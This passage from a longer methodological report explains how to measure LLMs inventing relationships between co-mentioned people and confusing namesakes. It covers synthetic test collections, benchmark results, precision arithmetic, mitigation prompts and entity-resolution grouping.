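The last two question levels test for fabrication. Questions at one level are about a person or company with a plausible name that appears in no document, because it was taken from an unused part of the pool. The only correct reply is "Unknown". Questions at the other level are about something a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

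No LLM writes any of the text. Gong and colleagues made the same choice after a trial in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, introduced factual errors into generated articles. Newer models should make fewer errors, but even one added phrase such as "her old friend" would relate two people who are unrelated in the database and make the answer key wrong. A team that wants more natural prose can let an LLM write the paragraphs that contain no names, and have people check the rest against the database.

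To test whether the results depend on the particular documents, Roig also generated four collections with the same settings but different names and facts, and ran four models on each. The two best models' results varied by 1.5 percentage points across the collections and the weakest model's by 6.1. This is good evidence that a team can discard a collection after use and generate another, but weaker evidence about real files, since the documents contained no scanning errors or contradictions. The models also received all the documents at once, so the test did not cover retrieval.

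Roig (2026) applied the method to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* The table gives the lowest fabrication rate at each length, counting both kinds of question about missing things. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
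|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

The rows cover different sets of models, and the last one omits GLM 4.5 because it can't process that much text, so changes within a single model are more informative. From the shortest length to the longest, Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate rose from 7.04% to 10.25%, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7.04% to 69.53%. These are best cases, because Roig reports each model at the randomness setting that gave it the lowest rate. Even so, the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time at 32,000 tokens.

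The study appeared in March 2026 and tested models from 2025 or earlier, with no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Newer open and closed models have come out since. Later results would be a better guide for choosing a model, and it would be better still to run a test of this kind on the intended model at the intended length.

### Absent people and unrelated people

A system with a low fabrication rate on RIKER may still invent relationships between people. Suppose a collection mentions Daniel Orr and Lena Marsh but not Tobias Fenn. If an evaluator asks about Fenn, a system can answer correctly after a single search for his name finds nothing. If the evaluator asks how Orr knew Marsh, searches for both names succeed. The system finds pages that mention both people and must conclude that none of those pages shows a relationship. A system that never invents facts about Fenn could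 still report a friendship whenever two people appear on the same guest list.

The question about a missing pet deposit clause is a little closer to a test for false relationships, because the lease exists and only the deposit doesn't. But nothing in such a lease suggests a deposit, whereas two names on the same page do suggest a relationship.

Roig's results show that a model's ability at one task may not predict its ability at another. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air scored 90% and 91% at finding facts that were in the documents, but their fabrication rates were 49.5% and 3.4%. Resistance to inventing relationships could differ just as much from resistance to inventing people, so it needs separate questions. A RIKER-style database could easily supply them, since each question can be about two people who appear in the same document but whom no recorded fact connects.

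*Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, by Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues, comes closer to such a test. The researchers used two fictional collections written for training intelligence analysts, *Sign of the Crescent* and *Atlantic Storm*, in which a short paragraph describes each person. Two annotators verified every connection by hand. The researchers mixed paragraphs about connected people with paragraphs about "distractors", who had no connection to anyone else in the text, and asked models to list the connected pairs. GPT-4o, now an old model, missed many connections but invented few, even as the text grew longer. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had low precision.

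GPT-4o's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how models treat co-mentions. Each person had a separate paragraph, so unrelated people didn't have to appear in the same passage. The connections in the key were also based on shared activities, affiliations or co-occurrences, so some "true" ties may be little more than co-mentions. The study's main score subtracts 1 for each missed connection but only 0.5 for each invented one. That weighting may suit an analyst looking for leads, but for claims about named people, a team should report the two kinds of error separately or reverse the weights.

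Gong and colleagues' PhantomWiki generator offers more control over who is related to whom. It creates family trees, adds friendships at random, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into short articles, one per person, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The articles state only immediate relationships, and a logic program derives the others. For example, if Ann's brother has a son called Tom, the program lists Tom as Ann's nephew even though no article calls him that. The same approach can produce relationships that a reader can establish only by combining two documents.

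PhantomWiki also resists memorisation because it can produce so many different friendship networks. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so there are 2^1,225 possible networks. Gong and colleagues generated 100,000 articles with questions in under six minutes on ordinary processors, and a million in just under four hours.

Its weakness for this purpose is that an article names other people because they are the subject's relatives or friends. David's sister and David's friend may be unrelated to each other, and the logic program could confirm that, but David is tied to everyone his article names. This is far from true in an email archive. The experiments also gave everyone a unique name, although the software can repeat names.

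### Fictional plots and planted documents

The 2014 VAST Challenge, one of a series of contests in visual data analysis, provides a collection closer to what an investigation would involve. *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) describes its 845 news reports, each 500 to 1,000 words long, about events that lead to a kidnapping on the fictional island of Kronos. The task is to work out which relationships may explain the disappearance. The reports are more varied than template text, and the relevant facts are scattered among irrelevant ones.

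Coscia and Endert had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, extract a knowledge graph from the reports and asked six professional analysts to explore the collection with it. One analyst failed to find a fact and couldn't tell whether the documents lacked it or the model had missed it. A complete answer key would have resolved this, but the known plot doesn't establish what the reports support about pairs of names it doesn't connect. The collection is also public and more than ten years old, so models' training data may include both the reports and published solutions.

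In planting, a team copies the collection it wants to study and adds generated documents about invented people who appear nowhere else in it. The team runs the system on the mixture and scores only claims about the invented people. The real documents supply the bad scans, duplicates and volume that templates lack.

The team must search the original collection for each invented name, including initials and likely misspellings, because a real namesake would make the answers uncertain. Planted pages should match their neighbours in format and pass through the same printing, scanning and text recognition. Roig points out that a fact that doesn't belong in its surroundings is easier to find. The team can check the match by giving people a mixture of planted and real pages and seeing whether they can tell them apart. Planted documents should never mention real people, and the altered copy should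 stay private, because the test could otherwise start a rumour.

### A design with unrelated pairs

The design below can serve as a generated collection or as a set of documents to plant in an existing one. It has 1,400 scored pairs, though the numbers are a suggestion. Each person appears in only one pair, so that one confusing person can't affect many results.

| Group | Pairs | What the documents contain | Correct reading |
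|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 300 | Both names in 1, 4 or 16 documents, for separate reasons | Co-mention only |
| Related | 300 | The same kinds of document, one of which states that the two met | They met |
| Namesakes | 100 | Two people with one name, only one of whom met a third person | The meeting belongs to that one |
| Denials | 100 | One person denies ever meeting the other | A denial |
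| Allegations | 100 | A third person alleges that the two acted together | An allegation, with its source |
| Contact lists | 100 | One person's address book contains the other's number | One listed the other |
| Mailing lists | 100 | Both receive the same company newsletter | Co-mention only |
| Photo lineups | 100 | A suspect and 19 fillers on one list | Co-mention only |
| Two-document ties | 100 | A memo records that Orr met "the tenant of 14 Mill Lane", and a lease names the tenant | They met |
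| Broken two-document ties | 100 | The same, but the lease ended before the meeting | No tie established |

The related pairs help detect a system that avoids false claims by claiming nothing. Each has a matching unrelated pair whose documents come from the same templates but differ in the names and one sentence. For example, a document for a related pair might contain "Marsh met Lund after the session", while its match contains "Marsh and Lund both spoke at the session" with the names changed. If a system reports a relationship in both cases, it is not responding to the sentence that distinguishes them.

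The collection also needs pairs of documents that share a detail, such as an address, but don't establish a relationship when combined. Without these pairs, a system could score well by linking any two documents that share an address. The namesake group is only a first check for mistaken identity. Further tests need to vary how much detail the documents give to tell namesakes apart.

For the photo lineups, the team should generate 100 lists and score one pair from each, the suspect and a filler chosen in advance. A system that misreads a list will probably misread many of its 190 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent tests. Half the lists should have a heading that identifies them as lineups, and the other half should be bare lists of names, like the one that misled Khanna.

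The number of pairs in each group limits what a good result can show. If a system makes no errors on *n* independent pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 pairs and 3% for 100. Testing on the smaller groups can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show that a system is safe for a collection with thousands of names.

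Before running any system, the team should give two people the documents for a sample of pairs, without the answer key. If they see a relationship where the key has none, the template needs rewriting. A sentence meant to be neutral, such as "Marsh and Lund arrived together", can easily imply a relationship.

### Isolating the effect of co-mention frequency

In real files, people who often appear together are more likely to know each other, so a system may learn to treat appearing together often as evidence of a relationship. Some tools use frequency by design, as in VisPile, where the number of documents behind a record serves as a rough sign of how far to trust it. To measure the effect of frequency alone, a team has to vary how often two people appear together while keeping their true relationship the same.

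One way to build the collection is to generate three versions of it, each containing the same 300 related and 300 unrelated pairs. Each pair shares one document in one version, four in another and 16 in the third. The assignment of these numbers to versions varies between pairs, so every version has 100 related and 100 unrelated pairs at each number of shared documents. In each version, a related pair gets exactly one statement that the two met, however many documents they share.

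Frequency of co-mention must not become mixed up with how often each person appears. Every person in these pairs should therefore appear in 16 documents in every version:

| Documents shared | Documents with only one of the two | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 + 15 | 31 |
| 4 | 12 + 12 | 28 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 |

With 200 pairs at each frequency, each version needs 200 × (31 + 28 + 16) = 15,000 documents for this part of the test. Generating them takes minutes. Most of the cost comes from running the system on all three versions.

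The type of shared document matters as much as the number. Two people who attend the same 16 small dinners probably do know each other, and a system could reasonably infer that. The shared documents should be ones that don't add up to evidence of a relationship, such as press digests, trade directories and long alphabetical membership lists, because each name is included independently of the others.

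Suppose a system reports ties for 6 of the 300 unrelated pairs (2%) when each pair shares one document, 15 (5%) when they share four, and 45 (15%) when they share 16. The people and the facts about them stay the same, so the increase in false ties comes from the extra co-mentions. For the related pairs, if "met" becomes "longtime associate" as the number of shared documents grows, the system is treating repetition as evidence of closeness. A team can also replace the 16 different documents with 16 copies of one to test whether duplicates have the same effect.

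The wording of the questions needs similar control. "How did Marsh and Lund know each other?" presupposes a tie, while "What do the documents record about Marsh and Lund?" allows the answer "nothing beyond a shared list". Users will ask both kinds of question, so the team should test both and report the results separately. The team can score replies automatically if the system must choose one of the nine levels of claim strength and cite its documents. If the system replies in free prose, someone must still decide what each reply asserts, even when the facts are certain.

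### From the test to a real collection

Half of the 600 matched pairs are related, far more than in most real collections. Even in Re-DocRED, 94% of pairs have no labelled relationship. Precision depends heavily on this proportion, so precision measured on this test would be misleading for other collections.

Suppose a system finds 90% of true relationships and reports a false relationship for 2% of unrelated pairs. The table gives its precision for different shares of related pairs.

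| Share of pairs that are related | True ties reported per 10,000 pairs | False ties reported per 10,000 pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the matched pairs | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 6%, as in Re-DocRED | 540 | 188 | 74% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The system is the same in every row. The team should therefore report the false-tie rate among unrelated pairs and the recall among related pairs, and wait to report precision until it has estimated how many pairs in the real collection are related. Annotators can make this estimate by reading a random sample of co-mentioned pairs from the real files. The sample can be much smaller than a full set of reference annotations, but it has to include pairs that no system has linked.

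## Measuring invented relationships in extraction

When a system extracts the claim "Richard Voss dined with Daniel Orr" from the Geneva memo, it may have misidentified "R. Voss", misread what a seating plan establishes, or both. To measure only the misreading, an evaluator labels every mention of a person, including pronouns, with that person's number: "Ms. Hale (1) had seated R. Voss (2) beside Daniel Orr (3) at the Geneva dinner, but he (3) cancelled." The system then only has to judge how 1, 2 and 3 are related.

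For each pair, the system picks one of the nine levels of claim strength and cites supporting passages. If the document only mentions the two names in the same passage, any answer above level 3 is an invented tie. The false-tie rate is the share of all unrelated pairs in the documents for which the system invents a tie. The denominator includes pairs the system never mentioned, since omitting them was correct.

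Evaluators can ask the system about each pair, or ask it to list every relationship in the document and treat unlisted pairs as "no relation". Asking for a list avoids suggesting that a particular pair is related, but the system can more easily leave out faint relationships. The test should use the same form as the finished system. A second run without the supplied numbers shows how many more errors appear when the system has to work out who is who.

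### Names in place of reading

Developers once used co-mention to label relationships in training data. Under distant supervision, which became common after 2009, they took pairs of related entities from a database and labelled the sentences that contained both names as examples of the relationship. One such database, Freebase, held 116 million facts about 9 million entities, so developers could label huge amounts of text without reading it. But a sentence can name a founder and a company without saying who founded it. When researchers checked such labels by hand in 2010, they found that the sentence did not express the labelled relationship in about 13% of cases from Wikipedia and 31% from the *New York Times*.

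In those errors, the text didn't support the relationship, although the database did record one between the two entities. A model trained on such labels can still learn to treat the names themselves as evidence of a relationship.

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) measured how much models relied on names. They trained and tested BERT, a 2018 language model, on TACRED with different parts of each sentence removed.

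| What the model saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| The full sentence | 0.68 |
| The sentence, with each name replaced by its type, such as "person" | 0.69 |
| The sentence, with both names masked | 0.57 |
| The two names and nothing else | 0.47 |
| The two types and nothing else | 0.28 |

A model that never saw the sentence reached about two thirds of the full score. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), a review of the field, describes a similar experiment in which models given only the names sometimes did better than models given the text with the names masked. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system reads the text.

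A model that relies on names can miss real relationships as well as invent false ones. In TACRED's training data, Bank of America appeared only in pairs with no relation, and BERT then missed the relationship in a sentence stating that the bank had acquired another lender. Replacing names with a generic label causes different mistakes. In one sentence, a woman says that she fought a church to give birth to her daughter. The woman's name and "she" refer to the same person, but after both were replaced with "person", the model labeled them as parent and child.

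Another shortcut is for a model to recognise the relationship a sentence states and assign it to any two entities of the right type. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a model could assign the birth date to John. Such errors rarely lower a model's score on TACRED, because most of its sentences have only one labelled pair. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) built a test for them in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*. They ran a SpanBERT model over Wikipedia and kept sentences in which it had given the same relationship to two different pairs, a sign that at least one answer was probably wrong. Two of them then labelled 10,844 pairs from 3,000 of these sentences by hand. In one of the sentences, "Loomis is married to Hilary Mills, who wrote a biography about Norman Mailer", the married couple is Loomis and Mills, but a model could wrongly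 pair either of them with Mailer.

Rosenman and colleagues then added half of the new pairs to the training data, retrained four models, and tested them on the other half. The arrows show the change from before to after retraining.

| Model | F1 on TACRED | Recall on the hard pairs | False-tie rate on the hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 70.8 → 71.0 | 90% → 86% | 58% → 17% |
| BERT | 67.5 → 69.9 | 68% → 86% | 36% → 27% |
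| KnowBERT | 71.5 → 72.1 | 83% → 82% | 38% → 17% |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 → 70.8 | 85% → 83% | 32% → 17% |

SpanBERT's false-tie rate fell by about 40 percentage points while its TACRED score rose by only 0.2, so someone comparing the two versions on TACRED alone would have seen little reason to prefer the second.

These false-tie rates don't apply to ordinary text, because the sentences were chosen to be hard. SpanBERT has the highest rate partly because the sentences were drawn from its own suspicious answers. A separate count avoids this selection problem. Of 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that named both a person and a religion, a RoBERTa model labelled 38% as stating the person's religion. In a random sample of 100 of those claims, 42 were wrong.

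All of these models are obsolete, but the shortcuts are easy to test for in a current LLM, which was also trained on far more text about real people. The generated collection described earlier needs three more kinds of unrelated pair. In the first, a sentence states a tie between two people and names a third: "Marsh met Lund while Orr waited in the car." The second uses roles that suggest a tie. For example, a court calendar could list Dana Pike as a lawyer in one case and Orr as the defendant in another. The third tests memory, and could use an invented, alphabetical list of library members that includes Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who were close friends.

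### How the share of related pairs affects precision

Early LLMs often failed to answer "none" even when told they could. *GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The prompt gave the model a list of relationships, some worked examples and a sentence with two marked entities, and told it to answer "NULL" if no relationship on the list applied. GPT-3 still tended strongly to pick a relationship, and its scores collapsed on test sets where most pairs had none of the listed relationships.

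| Test set | Pairs with no listed relationship | GPT-3's F1 | F1 of an imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 17% | 70 | 73 |
| TACRED | 79% | 32 | 33 |
| SciERC | 90% | 18 | 18 |
| ACE05 | 96% | 9 | 9 |

On all four sets, the hypothetical system in the last column finds 65% of the related pairs and invents a relationship for 60% of the unrelated ones. Its score falls because fewer of the pairs are related.

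A formula gives the effect on precision for any collection. Let π be the share of co-mentioned pairs that are related, *r* the recall and *f* the false-tie rate. Out of *N* pairs, π*N* are related and the system finds π*rN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are unrelated and the system invents ties for (1 − π)*fN*. Precision is the true ties divided by everything reported, and *N* cancels:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

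GPT-3 may not have behaved exactly like the imaginary system, because the sets differ in subject matter and the calculation ignores related pairs that get the wrong label. But the close match means that GPT-3's score of 9 on ACE05 is not evidence that it handled those texts worse than SemEval's. It may have invented relationships at a similar rate on all the sets. The worked examples may have encouraged this, because Wan and colleagues balanced them across the labels, so few showed a NULL answer. Some of the errors were also less serious than they look, because NULL meant "nothing on our list" and many NULL pairs had a real relationship that the list left out.

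For a collection of personal files, suppose that 5% of co-mentioned pairs are related, recall is 90% and the false-tie rate is 5%. Then:

precision = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%

Out of 10,000 pairs, the system finds 450 of the 500 real relationships and invents 475, so its precision is 49%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 51%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 65%.

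The formula also gives the test size needed for a target precision. For 90% precision in this example, the system can invent at most 50 ties among 9,500 unrelated pairs, a false-tie rate of about 0.5%. By the 3/*n* rule, a test needs about 570 unrelated pairs with no errors to support a rate that low. The design with 300 unrelated pairs can support a rate no lower than 1%, which would guarantee a precision of only about 83%.

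An average over the whole collection can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs come from letters, where 300 are related, and 9,000 come from lists, where 200 are. With the same recall and false-tie rate throughout:

| Source | True ties reported | False ties reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| Lists | 180 | 440 | 29% |
| Both | 450 | 475 | 49% |

A reader who applies the 49% figure to both letters and lists will doubt the letters too much and trust the lists far too much. Teams should estimate the share of related pairs and the false-tie rate separately for each type of document, since the false-tie rate probably differs between them too.

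### Political ties in German and Polish news

*Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (Solovev and Lasser, 2026) reports recent figures from real documents. The system reads news articles and builds a graph of politicians, parties, companies and other entities. Software finds the names and proposes matching entries in Wikidata. An LLM then reads the whole article, chooses among the entries or rejects them all, and outputs relationships of 102 permitted types, such as "spouse", "employer" and "criticizes".

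A German test compared models on the extraction step, giving each the same 74 articles, names and candidate identities. The names and identities were not necessarily correct, so the test only approximates one in which people supply the identities. The models all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
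|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 77.8% | 53.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.6, 35B, distributed | 71.3% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.6, 35B, on one processor | 68.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 79.7% | 44.9% | 57.4% |

The largest model has the best F1, but the smallest has the best precision. The smallest model's two-point lead in precision is too small to rely on, because the two middle rows come from the same model run on different hardware and differ by three points.

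The Polish test ran the complete pipeline, including the search for names and identities, on 100 articles. Precision was 57.4% and recall 49.3%. Two trained annotators had labelled the articles independently, and a model-assisted review reduced their 1,738 entries to a reference set of 1,094 supported facts. The system found 725 supported facts, 186 of which were missing from the reference. Solovev and Lasser counted those 186 as correct. Counting them as false would have lowered precision to about 43%, through the same kind of error that the corrected annotation sets revealed.

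At 57.4% precision, 725 supported facts come with about 540 unsupported claims, or more than five per article. The error rate looks lower when measured against the number of entity pairs. If each article named 15 entities, the 100 articles would contain 10,500 pairs, with about one unsupported claim for every 20. Some of these claims may misstate a real relationship rather than invent one.

The two tests used different articles, languages, models and reference annotations, any of which could move precision by several points, so the drop from 77.8% to 57.4% doesn't show how much precision is lost by adding the earlier steps. Measuring that loss would take running one model twice over the same Polish articles, once with the pipeline's own names and identities and once with corrected ones, and scoring both runs against the same reference.

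Both tests also gave credit for a supported relationship even if the system chose a looser or different label, a leniency that matters for claims about people. When the label had to match exactly, F1 on the Polish articles fell from 53.0% to 35.2%. The scores did not cover dates or identities, and models helped judge whether an article supported a claim. Solovev and Lasser call the figures development estimates and want independent people to review them.

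Claims about who held which office did much worse than average. In a graph built from 300,000 Austrian articles, only 18.5% of the person-and-office pairs matched Wikidata's records. Solovev and Lasser attribute this to vague office names and to models mistaking candidates for officeholders. The second error reports a plan as fact, as when a candidate for mayor appears in the graph as mayor. A vague label such as "minister" may be true and still fail to match, so the share of false claims was probably below 81.5%. An evaluator could estimate that share by checking a sample of the mismatches against the articles.

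In the Polish graph, the system also sometimes concluded from sentences of the form "X criticised Y's party" that X belonged to the party. This resembles the shortcut that Rosenman and colleagues found in much older models, which is to infer a relation from the types of entities a sentence mentions, here a person and a party. The result can be the opposite of what the article reports, since X may be an opponent. Solovev and Lasser dropped the extracted memberships from their main analysis of party conflict and assigned 18 leading politicians to camps by hand.

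### Remedies and how to test them

Developers can give the model an explicit "none" option, tell it not to infer relationships between entities just because they are mentioned together, require a quotation for every claim, or have a model check the claims afterwards.

GPT-3's results show that offering "none" as an answer is not always enough. Wan and colleagues raised F1 on ACE05 from 9 to 69 by using a smaller model, trained on the task, to pick worked examples that resembled each test sentence, including examples with no relationship. The smaller model scored 70 on its own, so it probably accounts for most of the gain. A team without thousands of labelled sentences can still include several examples of co-mention in the prompt. Besides the co-mention label recommended earlier, the model needs a separate answer for "related in a way that is not on the list".

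Defining the labels can help too. Solovev and Lasser tried several versions of their instructions on 20 Polish articles, this time requiring the exact label.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cover everything in the article | 43.7% | 32.2% |
| Definitions and direction hints for all 102 types | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| The same, then a check of each claim against the article | 72.1% | 38.5% |

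The definitions improved both measures, which is unusual, since most ways of making a system more careful also make it miss more.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) combine a direct instruction with two of the other remedies. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other web pages. Their prompt includes the rule "Do not infer a relationship merely because two actors are mentioned together." It adds that taking part in the same event or project does not link every pair of participants, and that the model must report a possible acquisition as only possible. The model may return an empty list, and it must copy one or two exact excerpts for each claim.

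Cen and colleagues checked 50 random records against their sources. Forty-five were correct in every field they compared, and one described a completed investment as proposed. The other four could not be verified, for example because a page had disappeared. None of the 46 verifiable records contained an invented tie, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as 6.5%.

There is little reason to expect the same result from a box of private letters. Cen and colleagues found their pages by searching for words such as "partnership", "investment" and "merger", so the organisations named together were unusually likely to be related. By the precision formula, even a mediocre false-tie rate lowers precision only slightly in such a collection. The check also covered the whole prompt at once, so we can't tell from it which rule produced the result.

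When a model must support each claim with a quotation, software can catch invented quotations by checking that the words occur in the document. But an accurate quotation may not support the claim. For example, "Guests: Daniel Orr, Lena Marsh" isn't evidence that Orr knew Marsh. A model can also cut a quotation too short, so that "Marsh denies that she ever visited Orr's house" becomes "she ever visited Orr's house". A person or a second model has to read the quotation with the surrounding sentences and judge whether it supports the claim.

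In one of the four records that Cen and colleagues could not verify, the model claimed that the AI company Cohere had moved towards deep integration with SAP, a software company. The quoted evidence, "the company pivoting strategy toward deep integration with Oracle and SAP stacks", never names Cohere. The prompt required excerpts that support both parties, but the model still rated the evidence as explicit. The claim may well be right, but the page is gone and the quotation alone is not enough to check it. Systems that rely on quotations should keep a copy of every source. Evaluators should also test whether claims rated "explicit" are wrong less often than the rest before anyone uses that rating as a filter.

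Of the remedies, the second check has the clearest measured effect. In Solovev and Lasser's experiment, the extraction model checked its own claims against the article. The number of unsupported claims for every 100 supported ones fell from 79 to 39, but the system also lost about 9 of the 114 reference facts it had found. The experiment covered only 20 articles. Models also judged the final answers, so a mistake that both the checker and the judge make would not show up in the score.

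If the check also discards about 8% of true ties and 55% of false ones elsewhere, it would keep 414 of the 450 true ties in the earlier example and about 214 of the 475 false ones. Precision would rise from 49% to 66%, a large improvement, but about a third of the remaining claims would still be false.

The evaluator should test the checker on claims known to be true and on altered copies in which one name, the direction or the strength of the relationship is wrong. The test counts how many of each the checker rejects. A checker that rejects wrong names but passes "longtime associate" when the source describes a single meeting will make the output look cleaner but leave in exaggerated relationships, which are one of the most common ways to harm someone. The evaluator should also compare a different model as checker with the model that made the claims, because a model may accept its own misreading.

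How the question is phrased can also matter. Rosenman and colleagues tested models trained to answer questions such as "Who founded FB?" by pointing to words in the sentence, which requires finding the person who did the founding. On the hard pairs, the BERT version had a false-tie rate of 29%, compared with 35% for the ordinary version, but recall fell from 70% to 63%. SpanBERT improved far more, though its ordinary version started at a disadvantage. The equivalent for an LLM would be to ask "Whom does the document say Marsh met?" instead of "What is the relationship between Marsh and Orr?"

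To find out which remedies help, a team can run every combination on the same documents. Four remedies that are each on or off make 16 combinations. With one shared document for each of the 600 matched pairs, that means 9,600 readings, not counting the second checks. Because the team tests every combination on the same pairs, the evaluator can see which answers change. Suppose the plain prompt invents ties for 30 of the 300 unrelated pairs, and adding the instruction fixes 15 of these but creates 3 new ones. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

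The 300 related pairs need the same comparison, divided into relationships that the document states and those it only implies. A strict instruction is most likely to reduce recall on implied relationships, such as two people whose letters make no sense unless they knew each other. To avoid this loss, a reporter looking for leads might leave the instruction out and read the passages, while a site that publishes the graph directly should keep it.

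## Measuring mistaken identity

The extraction tests gave the system the entity that each name referred to, so it could not mistake Rita Voss, the interpreter, for Richard Voss, the banker. A test of entity resolution withholds that information. People group the mentions in a sample by entity, the system groups the same mentions on its own, and the evaluator compares the two groupings.

### From names to groups

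Entity resolution usually starts with blocking, which selects candidate pairs of mentions to compare. A million mentions form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare, so software keeps only pairs with something in common, such as a similar surname or the same phone number. Later steps can't recover a true match that blocking misses, because they compare only the selected pairs. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, give the example of a scanning error that turns "Heuslein" into "Hauslein". On three datasets, their basic method kept between 97.7% and 100% of the true matches. An evaluator should report this share separately, since a better matcher can't raise it.

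Next, the system scores each candidate pair. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's national statistics agency, published the classic method in 1969. For each detail in the records, it uses two probabilities:

- *m*, the probability that the detail agrees if both records refer to the same person
- *u*, the probability that it agrees if they refer to different people

Agreement on a detail multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). The product of these factors is the likelihood ratio. A missing detail normally leaves the odds unchanged. The values below are invented.

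| Detail | *m* | *u* | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (Voss) | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 0.05 |
| First initial | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Occupation | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.20 |

Suppose a system compares "R. Voss" in the memo with "Richard Voss, banker" in a letter. The surname and initial agree and the memo gives no occupation, so the likelihood ratio is 950 × 19 = 18,050. Multiplying this ratio by the odds before the comparison gives the odds that the two names refer to the same person. If the collection has one matching pair for every 50,000 that don't match, the resulting odds are 18,050 / 50,000, or 0.36 to 1, a probability of 27%. The probability would be 94% if the memo had called R. Voss a banker and 7% if it had said interpreter. With a surname as common as Smith, which about one person in 100 might share, the surname and initial alone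 would give only 3%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the details are independent, which is often untrue for relatives. If Rita and Richard are siblings, they may share a home town as well as a surname, and the calculation would wrongly treat the town as independent evidence.

Fellegi and Sunter set two cutoffs. Pairs that score above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one count as non-matches, and people review those in between. Many newer systems only label pairs as matches or non-matches. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes how clerks at the Canadian agency still check samples of pairs to measure accuracy.

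Some systems match people and things using little besides their names. *MediaGraph* (Bali and Kaushik, 2026) merges names in Indian news using rules about spelling and initials. In the paper's own examples, such rules must keep Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh apart but merge Lalu Prasad and Lalu Prasad Yadav, who are the same politician. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge-graph pipeline that represents each mention by its name and type. This separates Paris the city from Paris the person, but two bankers called Richard Voss would start out with identical entries.

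Last, the system groups the matches. If A matches B and B matches C, the usual method puts all three in one group. As *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the software can infer that A and C match without comparing them. This inference is sound when both matches are correct, but one wrong match is enough to put two different people in the same group.

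Pavani and colleagues illustrate this with three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One has a Portland address and phone number, one has a Seattle address and phone number, and one has only the name. The name-only record scored 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle one. Because it matched both, grouping merged the two restaurants, although the system had never compared them with each other. The name "R. Voss" could link Richard Voss and Rita Voss in the same way.

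The damage depends heavily on the data. Pavani and colleagues tried three ways of grouping records and measured F1 over pairs of records. The first joins each record only to its best match. The second chains all matches together. The third also chains matches, but before merging two groups it compares up to three typical records from each, and it does not merge them if any comparison fails.

| Dataset | Records | Best match only | Chained | Chained with a check |
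|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations (Cora) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Place names | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Music | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Largest set (NCV) | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining greatly improved results on the citations but made them much worse on the two largest datasets, where common values linked unrelated records into enormous groups. Pavani and colleagues suggest that chaining is safe when precision without it is above 0.9. But on their place-name data, chaining lowered F1 even though precision without it was 0.994. A team should test grouping on its own full dataset.

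The check would compare Richard with Rita directly and probably keep them apart. But it wouldn't settle who "R. Voss" is, and since each record first joins its best match, the system could still record Richard, the banker, as having attended the dinner instead of Rita. For claims about people, it is safer to leave "R. Voss" in a separate group until a document identifies her. That risks a false split, but a claim about an unidentified R. Voss does Richard less harm than one that names him.

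Matches that the system inferred without comparing the pair directly are also a good place to look for errors. In one test in *TransClean* (2025), the matcher accepted 213,000 of 430,000 candidate pairs, too many for people to check. The method therefore focuses on matches that are implied by chaining but that the model never evaluated. In the restaurant example, a reviewer using this method would check the match between Portland and Seattle first.

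### Scoring one false merge

Two measures are common. Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs a system grouped together that refer to the same entity. Pairwise recall is the share of matching pairs that the system grouped together.

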